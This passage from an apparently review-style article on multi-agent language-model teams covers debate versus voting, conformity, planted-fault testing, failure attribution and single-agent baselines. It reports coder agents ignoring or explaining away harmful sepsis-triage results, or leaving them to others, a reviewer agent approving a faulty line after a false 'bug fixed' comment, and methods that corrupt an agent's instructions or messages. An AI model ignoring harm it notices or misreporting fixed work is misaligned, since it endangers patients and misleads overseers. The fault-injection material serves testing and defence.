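| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

DEAR improved both rates on all four benchmarks. Just making the agents less likely to change their answers would not do that. DEAR's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics questions was 72.3%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a vote. On four sets of other questions, it was 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for debate and 68.2% for a vote. DEAR also used about a third as much text as ordinary debate, because the agents read fewer answers.

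The method worked on these benchmarks, but it is less clear why. When two agents disagree with a third, their similarity doesn't show which side is right. The network may have learned patterns that help on average, such as letting a lone agent recheck its work without influence from the others, or relying more on an agent with a particular role. Some of the conformity rates must also be based on few cases, because ordinary debate on GSM8K ended with only 26 wrong answers out of 400. The paper doesn't give the counts behind the rates.

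With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR also beat ordinary debate, by 13 points on mathematics and almost 7 on other questions. That test used at most 100 questions per set and did not compare DEAR with a vote. Wu and colleagues leave collaborative coding and open-ended planning to future work.

### When a debate can beat a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, identify two conditions for a debate to beat a vote. Some agent usually has to find the right answer, and the group then has to recognise it even if most agents disagree. They divide the gain in accuracy over a vote into three parts:

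gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions where at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and R is the fraction of these that the debate corrects. N is the share where no agent has the right answer at first, and I is the fraction of these where it emerges during the discussion. V is the share where the initial vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that the debate makes wrong. The method is the same as for correction and corruption rates, with the group's initial vote as the first draft.

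*Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports 1,754 debates among three agents. The majority was right in 74.3% of them, and a minority had the right answer in another 10.0%. If a method for overruling majorities wrongly overturned 5% of the correct ones, accuracy would fall by 3.7 percentage points. The method would then have to recover more than 37% of the correct minority answers to improve accuracy overall.

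Zhao and colleagues found that debate can beat voting when both use the same amount of computing. Four debating agents running on Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers. Most of this lead comes from a set of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and voting scored 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained almost nothing from debate.

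Discussion may work better on questions about images. DMAD, which did badly on text, had the highest average accuracy on the image datasets with all five vision models that Li and colleagues tested. They suggest that agents using different methods pick up different details in an image, so the agents have more information to combine.

### Agents that know different things

The case for discussion is strongest when no agent has all the information. If one agent knows the loads on a building and another knows what steel is available, voting between their designs would not help, because each design would lack information the other agent has. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such situations in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*. In one task, a leader and two workers had to divide ten jobs among themselves. Each agent knew its own resources and only part of the shared ones. The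 team's score was the value of its plan as a percentage of the best possible plan's value, and a plan that broke a constraint scored zero.

With GPT-5.1, the team averaged 80.3 over 60 problems, while a single agent with all the information averaged 91.7. The team had to exchange facts in conversation, and some got lost or distorted. But with GPT-4.1-mini, the team averaged 49.7 and the single agent 40.5. Wang and colleagues read the conversations and found that discussion had given the agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes.

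They then gave every agent in the team all the information, so the agents no longer needed discussion to pool it. This team beat the fully informed single agent with all four models. GLM-4.7, for instance, scored 79.5 as a team and 58.5 alone. This is good evidence that discussion can correct errors, though the single agent had only one attempt and the team had up to six rounds. Allowing the single agent to revise its plan might have narrowed the gap.

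The same study shows that discussion can lead a team to abandon a correct calculation. In some runs, the agents could call a solver that found the best plan for the resources they believed they had. With GPT-5.1, the solver's last plans averaged 96.7, but the team's final plans averaged 76.1 and never exactly matched the solver's. The agents tended to redo the calculation themselves and adopt a worse plan.

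### When everyone leaves the check to someone else

A fault can also survive in a team because no agent looks for it or takes responsibility for it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in software projects with five Claude models. In one project, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both goals. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set of 100, which alone would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

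In some runs, a single agent built the whole program. In others, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a detection rate 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

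Another project was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Again, it could not meet all its targets at once. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this project, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results alone, or in a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to its results in a team on another task.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. It had to support every finding with a quotation. In the sepsis project, teams generally tested less and noticed harm less often. When they noticed it, they were less likely to fix it, and some agents ignored it, explained it away or said another agent should deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

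Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on sepsis was 24.1 points, but it shrank to 3.9 points when the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In the recommender project, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

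Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. For a safety document, the manager wrote down the requirements for the whole system and gave them to every coder. For a safety lead, the manager put one coder in charge of the safety of the finished system and allowed it to change any file. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the plain team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
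|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the document and the lead together was the most reliable. Either one alone helped in some cases, but the lead made almost no difference to the recommender. The effect of a group chat on the sepsis project ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6. Reviews by separate agents, the other coders or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

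The results were similar when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single agent on an ethics scale, and adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller for most other models.

A lower safety score in the software projects partly reflects a different choice, not just an error, because treating fewer patients also saves money. The study covers only Claude models, but its plain team resembles many engineering teams, which have separate agents for geometry, loads and code. For those teams, a comparable arrangement would be a written list of limits on stress and movement, and one agent who must run the complete model and can change any part of it.

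### From exam questions to engineering

Most of the evidence on conformity comes from questions with short answers, and much of it from small, older models. In those tests, an agent could judge a solution only by reading it, whereas an engineering agent can often run a test or a solver. In the beam example, A could enter the load at 3 metres in a finite element program and get 3 kilonewtons at the right support, however many agents say 7. The model in *Debate or Vote* does not include such evidence, so its pessimistic conclusion need not apply to errors that a test or a solver can expose.

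The risk that the majority wins because it is the majority applies more directly to assumptions that a solver can't settle, such as whether the ends of a beam are fixed. The agents have to settle these by persuading each other.

Having a tool also doesn't ensure that a team will use it. The coders in the sepsis project could run commands but often didn't test the complete program, and the GPT-5.1 team had a nearly optimal plan from its solver but chose another. The software should therefore run the decisive check itself. For disagreements that no check can settle, a team could require an agent to name the error in its earlier work before it changes its answer. B could have met this requirement after reading A's solution, but A couldn't have, because it had made no error.

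## Planting errors and tracing failures to their source

Suppose two teams each analyze 100 beams and get 90 right. In the first, the coder gets 40 drafts wrong, and the critic catches 30 of them in time for repair. In the second, the coder gets only 10 drafts wrong, and the critic catches none. On harder structures, where both coders get half their drafts wrong, the first team would get 87.5% right and the second 50%, if each critic still caught the same share of errors.

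An engineer can't tell from the score why a team failed, either. If a team reports 5 kilonewtons at the right support of the 10-metre beam instead of 3, the planner may have copied the load's position wrongly, or the coder may have ignored a correct plan. The critic may not have checked the position, or may have checked it and accepted the mistake. To find out, an engineer can plant a known error and watch how the team handles it, or read the record of a failed run to find where the error began.

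### Giving a team a faulty member

Engineers have long planted faults to test computer systems that must be dependable. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that they do this because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, whereas a planted fault can be controlled and repeated. The tester also knows exactly what the error is and where it entered.

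In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in six existing agent teams, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One method, AutoTransform, rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps its role but introduces mistakes that are hard to notice. The other, AutoInject, alters an agent's messages on their way to the other agents. The tester can set the share of messages that contain errors and the share of wrong lines in each. By default, AutoInject alters every message and replaces a fifth of its lines. The researchers made one agent faulty at a time and did not warn the rest.

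Each team had one of three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents exchange messages in both directions. In a hierarchical team, an agent at the top reads the work of several agents below it. A faulty agent lowered scores by an average of 23.7 points in linear teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 5.5 in hierarchical teams.

The hierarchy may not be what protected the last group. Huang, Zhou and colleagues explain that the top agent saw several versions of the answer, so it could compare a faulty one with a sound one. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code. The study also tested only two systems with each structure. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, without explaining the difference.

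An engineering team with a single coder is more like the linear teams. Scores also fell most in programming, by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for mathematics, 5.4 for judging texts and 4.7 for translation. Logic errors did more harm than syntax errors, which the agents recognised more easily and which one team caught by running the code.

Comments falsely claiming that a bug had been fixed misled all six teams. In one example, a program was supposed to report whether an account balance ever fell below zero, but it returned the wrong value when that happened. A reviewing agent found the mistake, but it approved the same faulty line when a comment said the bug had been corrected.

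Planted errors sometimes improved the result. One Fibonacci program already contained a wrong value when AutoInject planted another error below it. Another agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the new version fixed both errors. Testers therefore have to track the planted error itself, because the final score can rise or fall for other reasons.

The researchers tried two remedies. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's instructions that allows it to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table shows the share of 164 short programming problems that one linear team solved:

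| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Agent with faulty instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Altered messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Together, the remedies recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost to the agent with faulty instructions, or 96.4%, and did no visible harm when no errors had been planted. These recovery rates don't measure detection. The Inspector may have recognised the planted errors, or it may simply have written a better program.

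### Following a false fact through the team

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, measure what happens to a planted item on its way through the team. Their 900 tasks cover software engineering, data engineering and the running of computer systems. For a false fact, the researchers add a wrong statement to one agent's input and calculate

adoption rate = responses that treat the statement as true / responses from agents exposed to it

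The benchmark also plants rules, markers and private details. A marker is a unique string, such as the name of a data source, that must reach the last agent unchanged. The team's layers are the successive steps a message can pass through.

| What the researchers plant | What they count | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | Responses that treat it as true, out of all exposed responses | GPT 4.1 mini, 17.7% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40.3% |
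| A rule that other agents press the agent to break | Turns that break it, out of all turns under the rule | Qwen-3.5-35B, 0.9% | Llama 3.1 8B, 10.1% |
| A marker | Deepest layer it reaches, divided by the number of the last layer | Qwen-3.5-35B, 94.0% | Llama 3.1 8B, 62.6% |
| Private details from an earlier task | Details that reappear in the next task, out of all those planted | GPT 4.1 mini, 2.6% | Llama 3.1 8B, 4.9% |

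A program can search for markers and private details, but deciding whether an agent has accepted a false fact takes judgment. In one task, the planted false fact was that two services communicate on port 8080. An agent asked whether the traffic on port 8080 went both ways, so that it could set up the firewall. One annotator read the question as a sign of doubt. The researchers counted it as adoption because the agent was planning its work around the false port. Two annotators agreed on 84.4% of such cases. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did the scoring for the main results.

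The adoption rate doesn't measure detection either. An agent that never mentions the false fact counts the same as one that exposes it, so an adoption rate of 17.7% doesn't mean the agents caught the error in the other 82.3% of responses. The researchers also haven't yet tested whether these measures predict success on the task.

The structure of the team clearly affected how far the markers travelled. With GPT 4.1 mini, they got on average 50% of the way through teams in which several branches merge, compared with 78% in teams that only branch out. In one case, an agent passed on the name of a verified software image, and a second agent named a different image. The agent that combined their reports produced a valid configuration file without the verified image. A limit on a beam's deflection could disappear in the same way if only one of several reports mentions it. For false facts, by contrast,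 structure made a statistically significant difference with only one of the four models.

### Colleagues who give the wrong answer

The models in those two studies are old or small. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including several of this year's strongest, on a benchmark called UnCoBench. In each of its 1,000 problems, a main agent has to decide which of three candidates, if any, meets certain conditions, and then calculate a number. Other agents hold the records it needs. An answer is correct only if both the decision and the number are right.

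Every problem comes in four versions. In the reliable version, all colleagues answer properly. In each of the others, one colleague fails at first:

- **Wrong context:** the reply concerns the wrong place, period or definition, for example a clearance from April when the agent needed the one from March.
- **Incomplete:** the reply is true but too vague, for example "5–30 years" of experience when the minimum is 12.
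- **Missed:** the colleague doesn't reply to the first request.

The main agent can still get the right information by asking for it again. In the wrong-context version, a program confirms beforehand that using the faulty reply would change the answer.

| Main agent | Reliable | Wrong context | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
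| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

With reliable colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol looks slightly better than Claude Opus 5. But when a reply came from the wrong context, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 52.9 points and Opus's by 6.0. In the run records, Opus followed up on the faulty reply in 90.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%, which explains much of the difference. Most models handled a missing reply well, presumably because silence is easy to notice. When different colleagues failed in all three ways within one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol was right only 19.6% of the time and Gemini 45.2%.

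The researchers also gave six models increasingly specific hints: that something needed repair, which reply was affected, what was wrong with it, and finally what to do. In the wrong-context version, four models came close to their normal accuracy as the hints grew more specific. Their main problem was finding the error, as it was for the older models that Tyen and colleagues tested. The other two stayed far below theirs even when told what to do.

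In a simulation team, a wrong-context reply could give the strength of steel at room temperature when the coder needed it at 400°C. Asking the same question again may not help. *OrchestraBench* (2026) found that teams recovered much more readily from tool failures than from hidden faults, which retrying did not repair.

### Sorting failures by reading the record

Planted errors show how a team handles faults that a tester thought of. Finding the faults that arise on their own requires reading records of ordinary runs, called traces. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for seven widely used agent systems. Six expert annotators worked on more than 150 traces, from which the researchers developed MAST, a classification of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The categories are agents departing from their task or role, agents working against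 each other (for example, by withholding information), and teams failing to verify their work. MAST is more detailed than the list of causes that Li and colleagues assigned to failed debates.

Three of the annotators labelled the same 15 traces to test whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the sample is small, and people outside the project might agree less.

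Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures. The team stopped too early in 6.2% of failures, skipped a check or did only part of it in 8.2%, and checked the work incorrectly in 9.1%. Without the early stops, problems with the checking itself made up 17.3%. Better checks might prevent a larger share, because a good final check might also catch errors counted in other categories, such as a misread task. When the researchers added a higher-level check to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, its success improved by 15.6%.

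The percentages depend on which systems the researchers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in the teams studied for MAST shared a workspace and a central program that directed them. Some failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own records.

*Aegis* (2025) combines both approaches by planting errors modelled on MAST's 14 kinds of failure. Researchers can use the resulting 9,533 labelled runs to train and test programs that look for the source of a failure. An engineering team could do the same on a small scale with mistakes from its own failed runs.

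### Asking the agents who was at fault

Failure attribution means finding the agent that made the original mistake and, ideally, the step at which the agent went wrong. A label such as "incorrect verification" doesn't identify that agent. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) credits a benchmark called Who&When with defining the task. The usual method is to give the whole record to one outside language model and ask it which agent was at fault.

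*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the team's own agents identify the source of a failure. A separate model first lists every component that could have caused it, including people and equipment. Each agent then reviews the session and writes a report on its own conduct, what it noticed about the others and whom it suspects. In the full procedure, the agents also read each other's reports and question one another. Finally, each agent votes privately for one or more culprits, or for none, and the software combines the votes.

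The researchers tested the procedure on three sets of failures. The first contained 121 naturally occurring failures from Who&When. The other two had planted faults, one in a team that plans rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy and the other in a team of twelve agents that trades shares. The table shows how often each method identified the agent at fault in the trading team, over 102 trials per model. All columns except the first show votes by the team's own agents.

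| Model | One outside model | Vote after writing own report | Vote after reading all reports | Vote after questioning each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Two of the models scored 49 points lower when agents read each other's reports before voting. The trading sessions contained a harmless oddity, company results from quarters later than the simulated date, and most agents mentioned it in their reports. Agents that voted before reading the other reports usually named the true culprit. After reading that many others suspected the analyst who handled those results, they often kept their own suspect and added the analyst. Each vote was still partly right, but the analyst now had at least as many votes as the culprit. With DeepSeek, all twelve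 agents cast identical votes in 55% of cases after reading the reports, compared with none before.

When the agents questioned each other, this agreement broke up, but they then accused additional components that had done nothing wrong. In the rehabilitation team, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 63.3% with separate reports to 42.0% with the full procedure. On Who&When, where the records are short, conferring made no significant difference. The full procedure also used more tokens. In the trading team, it used four to six times as many as separate reports and about 80 to 110 times as many as one outside model.

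Voting after separate reports beat the outside model in all nine combinations of model and test set, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. This comparison slightly favors the vote, because the software always picked as many culprits as there were, a number that an engineer investigating a failure would not know, while the outside model sometimes reported no fault. The comparison between separate and shared reports is not affected, because the same rule applied to both.

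Attribution is also much less reliable for natural failures. On Who&When, separate reports led to the right agent in only 48% to 55% of cases, even though most of those teams had just three agents. The full procedure also usually missed one planted fault, in which an agent assigned to argue for an investment argued so badly that it weakened the case. It identified this agent in only 3 of 51 trials. Attributing a failure to an agent is therefore a reason to inspect that agent's work, but it doesn't prove that the agent caused the failure.

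### Right answers with wrong information in memory

All of this depends on somebody noticing a failure. Suppose the shared record for the 10-metre beam lists the steel at half its true stiffness. The support forces of this beam don't depend on stiffness, so the team still reports 7 and 3 kilonewtons, and the answer passes every check. If the user then asks how far the beam sags, the team uses the same record and reports twice the true sag.

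In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such hidden errors in medical and disaster-response problems. They divided the facts of each case among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added false statements to the agents' shared information. They then scored separately whether the team identified the misleading source, how well it rebuilt a correct shared record, and whether it answered the question correctly. The record score rewards keeping true facts and removing false ones. Across 21 combinations of model and problem set, teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly and scored 43.1% on their records, but identified the misleading source only 14.3% of the time.

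The teams could answer correctly because many questions didn't involve the false information. In medical cases, false facts appeared in 61% to 72% of the explanations for wrong answers but in only 14% to 19% of those for right ones. The researchers then took 100 cases where the answer was right but the record still contained false information, and asked for a full clinical plan instead. In 43 of them, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between two plans, but the answers to the original, narrower questions had revealed no problem in any of the 100 cases.

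A remedy called ReGround has the agents compare their private evidence before they see the shared information. It then checks each shared fact against trusted sources and rebuilds the record before answering the question. With GPT-5 on one set of medical problems, testing only the answers would have missed most of the improvement. The share of correct answers rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%, while the score for the record rose from 33.2% to 78.7%.

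### A test for an engineering team

An engineer can apply these lessons with a few dozen problems whose answers are known. For each problem, the engineer prepares a correct model and a copy with one fault, such as a beam end that is fixed instead of hinged, or a requested load of 10 kilonewtons entered as 10 in a program that expects newtons. The team reviews both versions without knowing which is which. A tool such as the one in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can plant faults in messages, model calls and tool results, and it saves paired records of the clean and faulty runs. The engineer still has to compare these records by hand.

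The table shows what to count, with invented results for 40 problems:

| Outcome | Counting rule | Faulty copies | Clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Before approval, an agent objects to the fault or to its effect | 28 of 40 | – |
| False alarm | An agent reports a fault that isn't there | – | 5 of 40 |
| Correct localisation | An agent names the support or unit that is wrong | 20 of 40 | – |
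| Repair | The final model contains the right support or unit | 18 of 40 | – |
| New damage | Something that was right at the start is wrong at the end | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The repair count on the faulty copies gives a correction rate for this kind of fault, and the damage count on the clean copies gives a corruption rate. Twelve faults went unnoticed, so an automatic check of units and supports would probably help most. In another 8 cases, an agent noticed that something was wrong but blamed the wrong part, for example the mesh when the real cause was a fixed end. A more detailed report from the solver might help with those. With only 40 problems, the detection rate of 70% could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, so a small difference between two versions of a team is weak evidence that one is better.

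The engineer should count repairs even when no agent detected the fault, because a coder that rewrites the whole program may remove it by accident. A script should read the supports and units directly from the final model, since a fault can remain there without affecting the requested result. The faults should also vary in size, because a deflection a thousand times too small is easier to notice than one five times too small. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that some teams did better when a message contained more errors, because the errors became easier to notice. If the developers change the agents' instructions after seeing the results, they need new faults for the next test, or they may only be measuring how well the team catches the old ones.

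## Comparing a team fairly with one agent

A team can catch most planted faults and still be a poor choice, because one agent with the same resources might do the job just as well. Checking this requires a single-agent baseline, which is the result of one model working alone on the same tasks. The comparison is fair only if both sides use the same model and tools, read the same domain instructions, get the same number of attempts, use about the same total number of tokens, and are judged by the same success rule. The token count has to include input tokens, because a team copies the same text into many inputs. The success rule has to apply to the final answer, so that a team gets no credit for a correct draft it later discarded.

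A team can outscore a single agent just because it makes more attempts. Suppose a model writes a correct beam program 30% of the time, and a test always recognises a correct program. With five independent attempts, the model produces a correct program 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. A team whose five rounds were no better than five independent attempts would also reach 83%, and would appear to gain 53 points over a single attempt.

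Running the code can make a similar difference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave language models an exam in office software. GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% when it answered in a single turn and 68.8% when it worked alone as a coding agent that could run and repair its programs. According to the paper, the number of repairs, the range of tools and the surrounding software all changed together, so debugging may not explain the whole 32.6-point difference.

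Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these effects better in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* On GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and reading files, Qwen3-8B scored 4.8% alone, 15.2% with tools, and 21.8% with tools and time to reason before answering. Handing the tools to three specialised helpers raised this only to 23.0%. On competition mathematics, however, the helpers raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.0%, while a single model four times the size scored 45.0% with the same tools. The team of agents also used fewer tokens than the single 8B agent, about 10,000 per question against 19,500. But the team kept compact notes in a shared memory, while the single agent reread its whole history at each step, so the notes may explain part of the difference.

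### Why splitting a fixed budget may not help

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from dividing up a fixed amount of reasoning. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its input, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Processing information can't add to it, so

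I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that made perfect use of C would do at least as well as one that saw only M. Real models use long inputs imperfectly, so Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the input is long or cluttered. The argument also covers only messages derived from C. A solver's output contains information that was not in C, so the inequality is no objection to a critic that runs a solver.

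The researchers tested the prediction with four models and five team designs, on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens of reasoning, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0%. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

### Ten agents in debate and ten agents alone

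In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) isolated the effect of reading other agents' work. Ten copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate group, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning before revising. In the comparison group, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer.

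The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school arithmetic problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and accounting. Qwen attempted 1,017 arithmetic problems, and every other test used 100 questions. Each test ran three times. The table also includes one agent that gave a single short answer and another that had ten times the output budget and was told to check its work.

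| Questions | Model | One short answer | One agent, larger budget | Ten revising alone | Ten in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 43.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 18.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
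| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 46.7% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate raised Qwen's arithmetic score by 33 points over one short answer. The agents gained slightly more by revising alone, so the discussion does not explain the improvement. The short answer was also a weak baseline because the instructions limited it to four lines.

Agents that debated never did better than agents that revised their answers alone. For Qwen and Ministral, debate did significantly worse than the best alternative on both sets of questions, while the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen did better on arithmetic when the agents read solutions to unrelated problems (63.2%) than when they read each other's solutions to the same problem.

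By the paper's count, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. Usually, nearly all the extra tokens were ones the agents read, not ones they wrote. On arithmetic, the ten Qwen agents wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem in both setups, but they read 15,812 when debating and 3,060 when revising alone.

The single agent with the larger budget beat debate in four of the six rows and came within 2 points of it in another. In the remaining row, Qwen on arithmetic, it was 15 points behind, so the paper's claim that this agent is comparable to debate or better across all models is too strong. The agent did use far fewer tokens. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7% as a single agent with 619 tokens per question, and 60.7% in debate with 17,401.

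After the debate, between 26.5% and 85.5% of agents, depending on the model and questions, gave the answer that had been most common among the others. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but the measure seems to include agents that already held that answer, so it overstates how many switched to it. Agreement between Llama agents is better evidence of conformity. On arithmetic, it reached 67.6% after debate and 46.5% after revising alone, with no gain in accuracy.

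The paper also reports an "oracle gap" of up to 32.3 points between how often at least one agent had the right answer and how often the team chose it. This gap is a poor measure of conformity. On MMLU-Hard, it was larger for all three models when the agents revised alone, probably because ten separate answers to a question with four options often include the right one by chance.

The harm of discussion is clearest in Ministral's arithmetic results. In the last round of debate, its agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. In 100 of 300 attempts, revising alone led to the right answer and debate did not, while the opposite happened in 17. In 56 of those 100, most of the agents had been right before the debate began.

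These results concern small models in an unguided debate, without roles, tools or a critic, and the paper limits its conclusions to that setting. Its smaller follow-up tests gave mixed results. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate again scored lower than revising alone, at 58.6% against 63.0%. With Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, debate reached 90% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87% for revising alone and 85% for a single agent, but it used nearly 15 times as many tokens as the single agent.

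### Which tasks gained from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks that require tools, which makes them closer to engineering. The tools and instructions were the same throughout. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams. In the "separate" team, the agents worked separately and software merged their outputs without comparing them. In the other, an orchestrator divided the work among the agents and checked their results.

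| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | Orchestrator and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Relative to one agent, the teams' results range from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% on crafting. Financial analysis divides naturally because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. Crafting an item may take just three steps in a fixed order, and the team used its effort to pass on information that every agent could already see. Agents that debated scored highest on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%), but only slightly higher than one agent. The software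 and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

In a finite element analysis, separate agents can study different load cases at the same time, but the geometry, supports, loads and solution must be done in order because each step depends on the earlier ones.

The paper's best-known figures describe how much errors multiply compared with one agent: 17.2 times for separate agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for an orchestrator combined with discussion, and 4.4 for an orchestrator alone. These factors estimate, from token counts, the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates. Separate agents failed 63.0% of the time, which is 1.18 times the single agent's average of 53.4%. The factors did not significantly predict success once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

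Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This fits the break-even condition for revision. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical term behind it is no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

Even this careful study may not have kept the budgets equal. The paper describes the total reasoning tokens as matched, but it also reports about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent as for the orchestrated team. Since their average success rates were almost the same, this suggests that the team used more tokens.

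### Teams of current models

With recent models, the gain from a team can be small or large depending on how researchers choose the tasks. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs and scored the programs with hidden tests. On randomly drawn tasks, letting GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer models delegate work to helpers raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. A smaller study with Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar patterns.

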